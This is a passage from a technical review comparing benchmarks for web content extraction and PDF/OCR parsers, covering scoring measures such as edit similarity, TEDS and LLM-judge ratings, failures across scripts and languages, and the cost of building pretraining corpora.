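WebMainBench, by Ma and colleagues, is the largest of these tests. It has 7,887 pages, 90% of them drawn at random from Common Crawl and the rest from popular websites. An annotator views each page roughly as a browser would draw it and clicks every element of the main content. A second annotator corrects the selection, and a senior inspector settles any disagreement. The team then converts the selected elements to Markdown to produce the reference text.

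The annotators select everything that belongs to the article, such as an abstract or a list of references, but not links to related articles. They also select everything that people wrote on the page, including readers' comments, but not usernames or timestamps. On the school's page, they would presumably select the paragraph, table, formula, Khmer sentence and Python program.

The overall score, ROUGE-N F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the runs of five consecutive words in an extractor's output match those in the reference. Dropping a table lowers the score because the output misses runs that are in the reference, and keeping a menu lowers it by adding runs that are not.

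Five-word runs are a weak measure of whether a formula or table is intact, so annotators prepared a second reference text for 545 pages rich in such material, with every formula, code block and table written out correctly. Formulas appear on 257 of these pages, code on 127 and tables on 179.

### A formula and a table scored by hand

For formulas and code, Ma and colleagues use edit similarity:

EditSim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − EditDist(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

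Here s₁ is the extracted string, s₂ is the reference, and EditDist is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The divisor is the length of the longer string.

The school's formula, `C = \frac{5}{9}(F - 32)`, has 23 characters. If an extractor prints `C = 59(F - 32)`, nine characters are missing, and the similarity is 1 − 9/23, or 0.61, even though the formula is badly wrong.

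For tables the team uses TEDS, which applies the same idea to the table's structure:

TEDS(T₁, T₂) = 1 − EditDist(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

T₁ and T₂ are now trees, with the table at the top, rows below it and cells below the rows, and |T| is the number of nodes in tree T. In the usual version, adding or removing a node counts as one edit, and changing a cell's text counts as a fraction of an edit, equal to the share of its characters that change.

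A short version of the boiling-point table has the headings "Liquid" and "°C" and the rows "Water, 100" and "Ethanol, 78". Its tree has ten nodes: one table, three rows and six cells. Its text, with one space between cells, has 30 characters.

| What the extractor returns | Edit similarity of the text | TEDS |
|---|---|---|
| The table intact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A table without the ethanol row | 0.63 | 0.70 |
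| A table in which one cell reads "Ethanol78" | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| A table that gives ethanol's boiling point as 87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Three plain lines: "Liquid °C", "Water 100", "Ethanol 78" | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The missing row counts as an error of three nodes out of ten. The fused row counts as 1.22 out of ten, 1 for the missing cell and 2/9 for the two extra characters in the other cell. The plain lines contain every cell in the right order but no table, so all ten nodes count as missing. TEDS therefore scores a table with a false boiling point far above plain text in which every number is right.

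### MinerU-HTML and its scores

Ma and colleagues also built MinerU-HTML, the extractor that scores highest on their benchmark. It first deletes scripts, style sheets, headers and sidebars, and most of the attributes in the remaining tags. It then cuts the page into numbered blocks wherever a browser would start a new line, but keeps each list or data table as one block. It also shortens long blocks, so that the model receives, for example, only the first 200 characters of a paragraph. These steps reduce the average page from 44,706 tokens to 5,735.

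A language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the blocks and labels each one "main" or "other". The software prevents it from outputting any other word, so it can't invent text as RolmOCR did on blank pages. The software then copies the "main" blocks from the original HTML and converts them to Markdown, with separate routines for formulas, code and tables. Tables with merged cells stay in HTML because Markdown cannot express them.

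MinerU-HTML tends to keep or lose a table whole, whereas jusText classifies each cell separately. Both MinerU-HTML and resiliparse can lose a table that a site has placed inside a sidebar element.

On the 545 pages, it beat both of the extractors behind the best-known open corpora by a wide margin:

| Extractor | Formulas (edit similarity) | Code (edit similarity) | Tables (TEDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
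| Trafilatura | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Resiliparse | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Resiliparse's score of 0.02 for tables mostly reflects its plain-text output rather than near-total loss. *WebMainBench*, the benchmark's own web page, lists a later run that tested trafilatura with two output formats. Trafilatura's tables scored 0.32 in Markdown and exactly 0 in plain text, although its ordinary text scored slightly higher in plain text (0.71 against 0.69). Resiliparse, which writes only plain text, also scored exactly 0 for tables, with 0.74 for ordinary text.

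These zeros mean that the scoring program found no tables in the output, as with the three plain lines above. They don't measure how many cells were lost. The program can optionally use a language model to find tables, which may be why resiliparse scored slightly above 0 in the first run.

The code scores have a similar weakness. According to Ma and colleagues, resiliparse often omits the markers that Markdown puts around a code block, so the code can't be told apart from the surrounding text. More seriously, Trafilatura often strips the indentation. Python uses indentation to determine which lines belong to a loop or a function, so a program containing either would no longer run.

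The formula scores are the most informative of the three, since LaTeX can be recognised in plain text. Ma and colleagues found that trafilatura often discarded formulas altogether, while resiliparse kept their text but lost the delimiters. But an average of 0.61 could mean that every formula was damaged like the "59" above, or that 61% were perfect and the rest were missing.

*Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by largely the same team, reports a score of 0.48 for jusText on the full benchmark. As expected from its rules, jusText scored lower on pages with tables (0.40) and code (0.38). On pages with tables, trafilatura reached at most 0.55 and resiliparse 0.55, while html2text, a converter that prints the whole page without filtering, scored 0.60. html2text had an advantage because the team also used it to produce the reference text, but the result suggests that the two extractors'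 rules for removing boilerplate did at least as much harm as good on these pages.

The scores for pages with formulas are less reliable, because software decided which pages of the full benchmark contain any. It labeled 7 of the 22 pages from CNN's financial news site as having formulas, probably because it mistook ordinary words between the dollar signs of two prices for math. Another 36 of the formula pages come from one small website.

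### Smaller gaps on other collections

MinerU-HTML's lead nearly disappears on WCEB, an older benchmark. *An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms* (Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal output as unstructured running text. The benchmark combines eight existing datasets totalling 3,985 pages, many of them news articles and blog posts. The reference is plain text, so extractors get no credit for preserving the markup of tables and code.

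*WCXB* (Foley, 2026) is a test from outside the MinerU team, with 2,008 recent pages of seven types, including forums, product pages and software documentation. Its score measures how many words the output and the reference text share, regardless of order. Claude, a language model, drafted the reference texts and checked them in four further passes, and one person reviewed the changes.

| Extractor | WebMainBench | WCEB | WCXB |
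|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Trafilatura | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MinerU-HTML's lead over the better of the other two | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The WCXB column covers the 1,497 pages on which Foley ran all the programs. On a separate set of 511 pages, trafilatura moved ahead of resiliparse, 0.84 to 0.82. Foley did not run MinerU-HTML on that set.

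Markup explains little of the difference between the first column and the other two. Liu and colleagues ran trafilatura on WebMainBench in three output formats, and its overall score ranged only from 0.61 for plain text to 0.64 for HTML converted to Markdown. The choice of pages probably matters more. Most of WebMainBench is a random sample of Common Crawl, which is closer to what a corpus builder processes than a collection of news articles is. Foley's results by page type support this. Trafilatura and MinerU-HTML score about the same on articles (0.92 and 0.93), but on forums trafilatura falls to 0.58 and MinerU-HTML only to 0.79.

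Foley's documentation pages, which often contain blocks of code, are a useful check on WebMainBench's code scores. Trafilatura scored 0.89 on them and MinerU-HTML 0.84, so trafilatura kept the words at least as well. On WebMainBench's code measure, trafilatura scored 0.13 and MinerU-HTML 0.91. The two benchmarks use different pages, but the contrast suggests that much of trafilatura's low code score comes from lost formatting.

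Foley's extractor scored highest on WCXB, at 0.86, but Foley had tuned it on the same 1,497 pages. It also came first on the 511 pages held out from tuning. For WebMainBench, the MinerU team wrote both the annotators' rules and the instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2, the language model that labelled MinerU-HTML's training pages. MinerU-HTML may therefore have been trained on the same definition of main content that the annotators used to mark the test pages.

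### Other languages and scripts

WebMainBench covers 46 languages, but 85% of its pages are in English and 9% in Chinese. The tenth most common language, Portuguese, has 17 pages, and the remaining 36 languages have about 160 between them, too few to score any of them separately.

*Cleaner Pretraining Corpus Curation with Neural Web Scraping* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an extractor, NeuScraper, and tested extractors in ten languages. The tests used ClueWeb22, a collection of web pages that Microsoft's Bing team gathered (Lemur Project, *The ClueWeb22 Dataset*). A commercial search engine's software, rather than human annotators, produced the reference labels for main content, using information about how each page looks on screen.

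The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Beautiful Soup simply prints all the text on the page.

| Language | jusText | Trafilatura | Beautiful Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43.0 | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| English | 22.2 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| Dutch | 12.8 | 59.9 | 53.5 |
| Portuguese | 3.0 | 61.7 | 57.2 |
| French | 2.6 | 62.2 | 56.8 |
| Spanish | 2.1 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Polish | 0.8 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
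| Italian | 0.5 | 62.9 | 55.7 |
| Japanese | 0.5 | 67.1 | 65.8 |

Xu and colleagues don't say which stopword list they gave jusText, but the scores look most like the result of using a German list for all ten languages. German comes first, and its close relative Dutch is well ahead of everything else except English, which would have scored 22 because some of its words are also on the German list. An English list would explain the French and Spanish scores, but then English should have come first and German should have been close to zero. The right list for each language would not produce a score of 2 for Spanish. Whatever the cause, jusText's English score is suspiciously low. It found only 13% of the main content in English, whereas it had an F1 of 0.71 in Foley's mostly English test.

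The French and Spanish figures are therefore weak evidence of how jusText performs when set up properly, but they show what can happen to pages in languages without a jusText stopword list, such as Amharic, Chinese and Japanese.

Trafilatura's scores vary much less, but on Chinese and Polish pages it did slightly worse than outputting all the text on the page. *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors for Web Pages* (Bournonville, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer drop on 1,689 news pages in five languages, whose main content had been marked in advance. Trafilatura's F1 was 0.88 for English, 0.87 for Greek, 0.80 for Polish, 0.76 for Russian and 0.56 for Chinese.

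Most of trafilatura's drop on Chinese pages comes from junk that it kept. It found 84% of the main content on Chinese pages and 91% on English pages, but only 50% of its Chinese output was main content, compared with 90% of its English output. Jung, Han and colleagues (2021) describe a likely cause. Many extractors recognise a menu by how much of its text is in links, but menu entries in Chinese, Japanese and Korean are often only two or three characters long, so this measure misses them. Commas, which Readability counts as a sign of prose, are different characters in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic.

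Jung and colleagues tested four extractors, including Readability, which trafilatura uses as a fallback. Readability's F1 was 0.63 on recent English pages, 0.64 on Arabic, 0.52 on Chinese and 0.45 on Japanese. The samples were small, with 24 Japanese and 43 Arabic pages. Their own method did better by using each element's position on the screen, but Common Crawl's archives generally lack the style sheets needed to draw a page.

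These evaluations give scores for Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, all fairly common on the web. None gives a score for Khmer, Burmese, Tibetan, Ethiopic or any Indian script. The nearest evidence for those scripts still comes from reading the extractors' rules.

### Main content is a judgment

Bournonville and colleagues examined pages with low scores and found that some reference texts included readers' comments, which most extractors are set to leave out. In Dragnet, one of the datasets in WCEB, comments made up 48% of the reference text. With comments included, trafilatura scored 0.84 and Readability 0.81. After the team removed them, Readability scored 0.90 and trafilatura 0.86. Two other WCEB datasets have the same problem, so a WCEB score depends partly on whether a program keeps comments. The rules for WebMainBench count comments as main content, which may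 have helped MinerU-HTML on both benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues also asked a language model, DeepSeek-Chat-V3, to compare MinerU-HTML's output with trafilatura's on 10,000 pages from Common Crawl. It preferred MinerU-HTML's text 72% of the time, weighted by how common each kind of page is. But its preference closely followed length. It chose MinerU-HTML in 75 to 98% of cases where MinerU-HTML's text was longer, and trafilatura in 51 to 92% of cases where trafilatura's was longer. Its instructions were to check whether tables, code and images had been fully extracted, which favours longer text. MinerU-HTML's documents were 16% longer on average.

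A high markup score also doesn't guarantee better training data, so Ma and colleagues went on to train models on the output of both extractors. TEDS would give a score of 0 to both the plain line "Water 100" and the worksheet's "Water 93", where the sea-level figure is missing. But a model can presumably learn water's boiling point from the first line about as well as from a Markdown row, while it could learn the wrong boiling point from the second.

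## PDF parsers tested on tables and formulas

The HTML benchmarks depend on people marking the right answer on each page. Researchers who test PDF parsers can avoid this work by generating the pages from LaTeX source, which then serves as the exact answer. Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, tested 21 parsers on 100 pages made this way.

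### Pages with a known answer

The formulas came from English Wikipedia, which stores them as LaTeX. Horn and Keuper excluded trivial ones such as x² + 1 and kept 319,000. For each page, their program picked a font, margins and column layout at random, then added blocks of filler text and formulas one at a time until nothing more fitted. The pages contain 1,411 formulas inside sentences and 641 on lines of their own.

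To score a parser, Horn and Keuper first had to find each formula in its output. Some parsers leave out the delimiters, merge neighbouring formulas or read straight across two columns, so they had a language model, GPT-5 mini, pick out the passage that matched each formula. They then used string matching to check that the passage occurred in the output.

These pages are easier than many real PDFs. None is a scan or uses a legacy font, and each has an intact text layer, so text-layer tools such as pypdf and PyMuPDF4LLM can return characters from every page. The filler text is in English, German, French or Spanish. The pages may be harder in one way, because the formulas are unrelated to the surrounding text and a parser can't use context to read them.

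### Scoring a formula

Edit similarity works badly for formulas because LaTeX has many ways to write the same one. If the correct answer is `\frac{5}{9}`, a parser that returns `5/9` scores only 0.18, while one that returns the wrong fraction `\frac{5}{8}` scores 0.91. Horn and Keuper found almost no correlation between text similarity and human ratings.

The character detection matching (CDM) measure compares a parsed formula with the reference formula as they look on the page. It typesets both with each symbol in its own colour and locates the symbols in the two images. It then pairs the symbols by identity, position and order, and calculates an F1 score from the pairs. However, CDM can give a perfect score to a formula in which a superscript has become a subscript. pypdf and PyMuPDF4LLM produce only Unicode symbols such as α, which CDM cannot process.

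Horn and Keuper instead asked GPT-5 mini to rate each extracted formula from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and meaning. To check these ratings, 30 students and doctoral researchers rated 250 pairs of formulas, with three people rating each pair. GPT-5 mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.34 for CDM. People also disagreed with each other. For one fraction with an error in its numerator, the three raters gave 1, 3 and 9, while GPT-5 mini gave 3 and CDM gave 0.929 out of 1.

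All 250 pairs came from one parser, made by Mistral, so the study does not test how well GPT-5 mini rates the plain Unicode output of text-layer tools.

### Scoring a table

Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, used the same approach for tables. They took the tables from papers posted to arXiv in December 2025, so the parsers were unlikely to have seen them in training. The 100 pages contain 451 tables.

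They object mainly that TEDS, which compares the structure and text of two tables, treats harmless and serious differences alike. Parsers often write "N/A" where the original has a dash, or repeat a merged heading over each column. These changes lower the score, although a reader loses nothing. Turning 1.12 into 112, or −2.8 into 2.8, makes the value wrong but barely lowers the score, because only one character changes.

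A language model, Gemma 4 31B, therefore rated the tables from 0 to 10 on whether a reader who saw only the extracted table could match every cell to its headings. On 518 pairs of tables that three people also rated, its ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the human average, compared with 0.68 for TEDS.

The human ratings were not fully independent, because the raters saw a list of possible differences written by a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Horn and Keuper consider the effect small, since Gemma did almost as well as Claude without having written these hints. But the hints could have moved the raters' judgments closer to those of language models in general. The leading models agreed with each other more closely than the human raters agreed among themselves.

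### Best, middle and worst

The table shows average ratings out of 10 for parsers from across the range.

| Parser | Type | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General vision-language model | 9.75 | 9.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General vision-language model | 9.76 | 8.43 |
| dots.ocr | Small vision-language model for documents | 9.43 | 8.73 |
| MinerU2.5 | Small vision-language model for documents | 9.17 | 6.49 |
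| olmOCR 2 | Small vision-language model for documents | 8.94 | 4.05 |
| pypdf | Text layer | 7.69 | Not tested |
| PyMuPDF4LLM | Text layer | 6.67 | 5.25 |
| GROBID | Parser for scientific papers | 5.70 | 2.10 |

Qwen3-VL scored highest on formulas and Gemini 3 Pro on tables, while GROBID scored lowest on both. The median scores among the 21 parsers were 8.94 for formulas (olmOCR 2) and 7.14 for tables (GPT-5 mini).

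pypdf's 7.69 looks high for a tool that ignores fraction bars. The average hides this loss because 69% of the formulas were inside sentences. Horn and Keuper limited these to a height of 10 points, which probably excluded most stacked fractions. A formula written on one line, such as a + b = c, can survive in the text layer.

PyMuPDF4LLM's output had no table structure, so TEDS could not score it. Gemma scored it 6.78 on simple tables and 3.91 on complex ones, where cells span several rows or columns. Merged headings lose their position in plain text, as in the school's worksheet.

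Ranking the parsers by TEDS instead of Gemma's scores would have changed the order. MinerU2.5 had a higher TEDS score (0.78) than the commercial parser Mathpix (0.74), but Mathpix's score from Gemma was 8.53, two points above MinerU2.5's.

### What is wrong in ten tables

olmOCR 2's tables averaged 4.05 out of 10, but most were either missing or nearly perfect. If every table had scored either 0 or 10, that average would mean that about six in ten were missing and four in ten were intact. A reader of the extracted text would see no sign of the missing tables.

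Ratings for GPT-5 mini's tables were spread mostly between 5 and 8, while more than seven in ten of Gemini 3 Pro's tables received full marks. In a sample of ten GPT-5 mini tables, a reader would typically find most of the numbers, but most of the tables would contain errors, such as a wrong value or a heading over the wrong column. Horn and Keuper note that a missing table may be better than a corrupted one, which is probably true of pretraining data too.

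olmOCR 2 probably misses fewer than six tables in ten on ordinary pages. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, tested it on PulseBench-Tab, a set of 1,820 tables already cut out of their pages. It returned a usable table in 92% of cases and reproduced 19.5% perfectly. About seven in ten tables came back with at least one difference, often a small one. The results may be better mainly because the parser didn't have to find each table on a crowded page.

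### Photographs and photocopies

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which shows how much parsers depend on clean pages. Language models wrote 1,475 documents as HTML, including invoices, medical records and contracts. A browser turned each into an image, and the HTML supplied the correct text, which people also reviewed. The benchmark has three versions of every page:

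- The clean version is the browser's image.
- The digital version has simulated damage, such as ageing, photocopying or uneven lighting.
- The real version is a phone photograph of a printout, photocopy or screen, or a screenshot compressed by social media.

Because the content stays the same, any difference in score comes from the condition of the image. The overall score, out of 100, averages text similarity, CDM for formulas and TEDS for tables. Across 58 models released up to September 2026, scores averaged 3.3 points lower on the digital version than on the clean one, and 11.6 points lower on the real one. TeleOCR, a specialised parser, came first on clean pages with 87.2 but fell to 69.1 on real ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 80.0 to 75.7, which put it first on real pages.

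GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest average over the three versions, 79.7, and the mean of all 58 models was 63.8. The digital version is probably the better guide for pretraining data, since web PDFs contain more old photocopies than phone photographs.

The scores are also well below those on the LaTeX pages. MinerU2.5 averaged 9.17 out of 10 for formulas on those pages but 56 out of 100 on PureDocBench. Part of the gap comes from harder images and part from CDM, which can penalize a correct formula written in Unicode.

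Some of the errors would be very hard to find in a corpus:

- GLM-OCR changed the total on a shipping document from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00, although it copied the same amount correctly in words.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro turned revenue growth of +11% into 112% on the digital version of a page but read the clean and real versions correctly.
- FD-RL, another specialised parser, read the Greek letters in "δ3–δ50" as fives and returned "53-550".

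### Weighing errors by severity

Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, tried to build the seriousness of an error into the score itself. Their benchmark from November 2026 has 4,317 pages, most of them from real documents such as financial statements and government forms. They sorted possible errors into levels and decided how many points out of 100 each should cost on an otherwise correct page:

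| Level | Example | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A skipped empty cell moves the other values to the left | At least 10 |
| Major | A merged heading no longer spans its columns | At least 5 |
| Minor | A spelling mistake | 1 to 25 |
| Harmless | Markdown instead of HTML for the same table | 0 |

The critical example is the error in the worksheet's `Water 93`. The ranges overlap, so the rules would allow a larger penalty for a minor error than for a critical one.

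Suppose a parser reads the worksheet's 93 as 98. The table's tree has 12 nodes, and half the characters in one cell are wrong, so TEDS is 1 − 0.5/12, or 0.96. In a table with 100 rows of three cells, the same error would give a TEDS of 0.999. ParseBench-2 aims to deduct at least 10 points in both cases.

To do this, the benchmark calculates two numbers and keeps the lower one:

S = min(m, c)

Here m measures how much of the page's content the parser recovered, and c is 1 minus the penalties for all its errors found, with a minimum of 0. A parser therefore cannot make up for a wrong number by copying the rest of a long page correctly. On one page, Mistral's parser invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave this output a score of 98.6, the same as a correct one, while ParseBench-2 gave it 58.7.

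Doulcet and colleagues set the severity levels by their own judgment. They also had coding agents adjust the scoring program until it met their targets, then reported how well it met them in the same kinds of test. The results show that the program follows their rules, but not whether those rules predict harm to a trained model.

They also work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, the top-ranked parser. LlamaParse's most expensive setting scored 90.1 overall, compared with 85.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77.1 for the best freely available model. On tables alone, LlamaParse scored 94.6 and Claude 94.1. Even LlamaParse averaged 0.63 critical errors a page across text, formatting, tables, charts and forms.

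### Where a strong parser still fails

LlamaIndex also built OCRia-1, a small vision-language model that Rangapur and colleagues described in October 2026. It scored highest on tables, charts and text formatting among the nine systems they compared, but they also report several weak points.

Old scans are the hardest category in the benchmark. OCRia-1 passed 48.9% of the tests on them and at least 81% in every other category. The other eight systems passed between 42% and 58% of the old-scan tests, so better training on clean documents hasn't solved the problem.

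Tables in Arabic, Greek and Korean scored between 0.70 and 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for tables in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Rangapur and colleagues had added pages with Arabic and Korean tables to the training data, but this modest addition didn't close the gap.

Very large tables also cause trouble:

| Cells in the page's tables | Pages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
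| 1–100 | 259 | 0.96 |
| 101–300 | 142 | 0.92 |
| 301–600 | 61 | 0.82 |
| 601–1,000 | 28 | 0.88 |
| More than 1,000 | 13 | 0.59 |

In the last group, the model's output ended abnormally on six of the 13 pages. A typical correct transcription would have taken about 24,100 tokens, almost the whole limit of 24,576. The print was also only about 8 pixels high, so raising the limit alone would not be enough. The group is small, but it resembles the dense pages that Hugging Face deleted from FinePDFs because RolmOCR had reached its own limit.

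### Parsers that have built corpora

The scores are least useful for judging FinePDFs, the largest open PDF corpus, because none of these benchmarks tested Docling or RolmOCR, the parsers used to extract its text. Hugging Face's account of misaligned columns and missing headers is better evidence about the corpus's tables than any score for another parser.

GROBID's scores matter for pretraining data because much of the scientific text in corpora such as Dolma came from the S2ORC collection. According to Horn and Keuper, S2ORC has 8.1 million papers that GROBID converted from PDF, compared with 1.5 million that have LaTeX source. If the version of GROBID used for S2ORC did no better than the one they tested, most tables in the converted papers were badly damaged or missing in the training data.

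The scores above are for olmOCR 2, but the Olmo 3 corpus may contain pages extracted with earlier versions. On PureDocBench, olmOCR 2 scored 71.9 for tables and an earlier version scored 59.7. Both scored about 53 for formulas.

The first version of olmOCR was trained on about 266,000 pages transcribed by GPT-4o. Most came from a collection of 240 million web PDFs, and the team removed fillable forms, files that pypdf could not open, and every document that a language detector did not label as English. Any ability to read Khmer or Tamil therefore had to come from Qwen2-VL, the general model that olmOCR is built on. The English filter did little harm to Olmo 3, which kept only English PDFs anyway, but it matters to anyone who runs the parser on other languages.

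olmOCR's prompt creates another risk. Along with the page image, the model receives text that pypdf has read from the PDF's text layer. *olmOCR* reports that this greatly reduced invented text. But for a Tamil page in the Baamini font, the prompt would include strings such as `jkpo;`, which could lead the model away from the correct letters in the image.

### Cost per million pages

When the Allen Institute released olmOCR in February 2025, it put the cost of converting a million pages at $190 on rented processors. MinerU cost $596, and GPT-4o cost $6,240 even at its discounted batch rate. Prices have since changed, but running a small model is still much cheaper than paying for a large one. The table uses prices and scores from ParseBench-2 and rounds costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

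| System | Cost per million pages | Tables (out of 100) | Critical errors per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducto r-1-mini | $1,000 | 86.1 | 1.33 |
| Muse Ember 1.0 | $2,000 | 89.0 | 1.20 |
| GPT-6.1 terra | $12,000 | 92.2 | 0.78 |
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | $28,000 | 94.6 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $65,000 | 94.1 | 0.75 |

LlamaParse makes roughly half as many critical errors as Muse Ember but costs 14 times as much. Reducto's model may look better than it is in the error counts, because it extracts almost no data from charts and so has fewer chances to get a chart value wrong. A higher price doesn't always mean better table extraction. In Horn and Keuper's test, Gemini 3 Pro cost the equivalent of $100,000 per million pages and scored 9.55, while Gemini 3 Flash cost $5,700 and scored 9.50.

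Parsing a billion pages would cost about $65 million with Claude Opus 5.5, about $2 million with Muse Ember and $190,000 with olmOCR at its 2025 price. The savings make it tempting to accept damaged tables.

Small models are narrowing this trade-off. Rangapur and colleagues report that OCRia-1 can process about ten pages a second on one B200, a high-end Nvidia processor, or a million pages in a little over a day. At a rental price of $5 an hour, that would cost about $140. On the original ParseBench, OCRia-1 scored 0.92 for tables, compared with 0.73 for olmOCR 2. LlamaIndex had not released OCRia-1 when the report appeared, but said it planned to make a version available.

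## Document readers tested across the world's scripts

The parser tests described so far mostly used pages in English and other well-resourced languages. Newer benchmarks cover many more languages, but they count different things, so results that seem to conflict can both be right. In one benchmark, the best models correctly read fewer than 8% of sentences in 148 of the world's scripts. In another, which covers 149 languages, five models score above 90 out of 100 for text.

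### Rendered sentences in 158 scripts

The low figure comes from *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, April 2026). They collected 16,375 texts in 158 scripts, mostly sentences of 30 to 100 characters, and made two images of each, one clean and one that looks like an old, badly scanned page. They then tested how well twelve freely available models and two commercial ones transcribed the images.

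The test counts mistakes by character error rate:

CER = min(1, (S + D + I) / N)

S, D and I are the numbers of characters the model replaced, left out and added, and N is the length of the correct text. The main score, Acc@5, is the share of texts with an error rate of at most 5%. A 60-character sentence can have up to three errors and still pass.

Kargaran and colleagues sorted the scripts into three tiers by how common they are on the web. The top tier contains only Latin, the middle tier has nine scripts, such as Arabic, Cyrillic and Thai, and the lowest tier has the other 148. The table shows Acc@5 on clean images.

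| Model | Latin | Nine middle scripts | 148 other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3% | 73.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |
| olmOCR 2 | 90.5% | 63.8% | 0.3% |
| RolmOCR | 89.6% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

The 7.7% is an average over scripts with very different results. Gemini read 12 of the 148 scripts at rates between 63% and 99%, among them Tamil, Gujarati and Armenian. It read six more, including Khmer and Tibetan, at rates between 1% and 32%, and scored zero on the remaining 130. Many of those 130 are historical, such as Linear B and Egyptian hieroglyphs. Others are in daily use, such as N'Ko and Adlam in West Africa and Ol Chiki in India. No model answered in the right script for any of these three.

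Each script counts equally in the average, although some have 100 test sentences and two have only one. The benchmark also renders Mongolian horizontally, although its traditional script normally runs from top to bottom.

The results for single scripts don't support the sharp break that Kargaran and colleagues describe between the middle and lowest tiers. Such a break would suggest that a model either has seen enough of a script or has not. But Gemini did better on Tamil (99%) and Armenian (97%), both in the lowest tier, than on Thai (68%), Hebrew (61%) and Arabic (59%) in the middle one.

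RolmOCR's scores matter most for existing training data, because Hugging Face used it to read the scans in FinePDFs. It passed 70% of Devanagari sentences, 33% of Arabic, 30% of Bengali and 3% of Tamil. It passed none in Khmer, Burmese, Tibetan, Sinhala, Amharic's Ethiopic script, Georgian or Armenian, so scanned pages in those scripts are likely to be badly garbled in FinePDFs.

olmOCR 2 did little better, with 4% for Tamil and zero for Khmer, so the general model underneath evidently didn't make up for the English training pages.

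### One script written as another

Models that don't know a script seldom leave the output empty. Kargaran and colleagues checked which script each answer used. Averaged over all scripts and models, 12.5% of answers were in the right script and 68.4% were in a wrong one. Another 13.1%, such as endless digits, were in no recognisable script, and 6.0% were empty.

When models transcribe text into the wrong script, they often use one related to the correct script. Models tended to write Syriac as Arabic, Coptic as Greek, and Grantha, an old script of southern India, as Tamil. They often wrote Gujarati in Devanagari. Gemini used Gujarati letters for every Gujarati sentence, but Qwen3-VL-8B, a freely available general model, did so for only 46%.

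Suppose a page about boiling points contains the Gujarati word for water, and a model replaces each letter with its Devanagari counterpart:

| On the page | In the output |
|---|---|
| પાણી | पाणी |

Both spell *pāṇī*. The output is also the ordinary Marathi word for water, so it doesn't look like an error. Language identification might label a page of such text as Marathi or Hindi, which would add Gujarati sentences to the wrong corpus.

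A model can also use the right script and still get the text wrong. RolmOCR produced Khmer script for 79% of the Khmer sentences, but none of its transcriptions were within 5% of the correct text. Such errors may damage a small corpus more than output in the wrong script, because language identification would probably label the text as Khmer and it would be kept.

As with tables, an empty output probably harms a corpus less than an incorrect one. Averaged over scripts, dots.ocr returned nothing for 42.1% of texts, while olmOCR 2 and RolmOCR almost never did.

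Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the language, the script and a list of the exact characters in each image, but this raised Acc@5 by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. The score did not change for 125 of 149 scripts. Chinese characters, however, gained more than 20 points, presumably because the list cut thousands of possible characters to a few dozen.

### Real pages in 149 languages

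The high scores come from *MORE* (2026), a benchmark published in July. Its builders collected more than 20 million PDFs from the web, sorted them by language, and took one random page from each of up to ten files per language. They left out English and Chinese. Gemini 3 scored highest for text, with 95.4 out of 100, followed by dots.ocr with 94.5 and HunyuanOCR with 93.8.

Part of the difference from GlotOCR Bench comes from the measure. *MORE* uses edit similarity, which counts every correct character, while Acc@5 counts a sentence only if it has few enough errors. If a model gets three characters wrong in each of 100 sentences of 50 characters, its average edit similarity is 94 and its Acc@5 is zero.

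A larger part comes from counting languages instead of scripts. Of the 149 languages in *MORE*, 80 use the Latin script and 26 use Cyrillic. A model that read those two scripts perfectly and no others would get full marks for 71% of the languages. It would read only two of the 158 scripts in GlotOCR Bench. Going by each language's usual script, *MORE* covers about 27 scripts, so it includes few of the 130 on which Gemini scored zero.

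The headline score gives even more weight to the common scripts because it averages over blocks of text. Pages in Latin and Cyrillic contain 7,138 of the 8,221 blocks, or 87%. The 20 languages that use South and Southeast Asian scripts, from Hindi to Khmer, account for 325, or 4%.

The results vary much more by group of scripts. *MORE* puts those 20 languages in a group called "Sanskrit". This comparison averages over languages and does not include Gemini 3.

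| Group of scripts | Languages | HunyuanOCR | dots.ocr | PaddleOCR-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 80 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 4 | 94.2 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Cyrillic | 26 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
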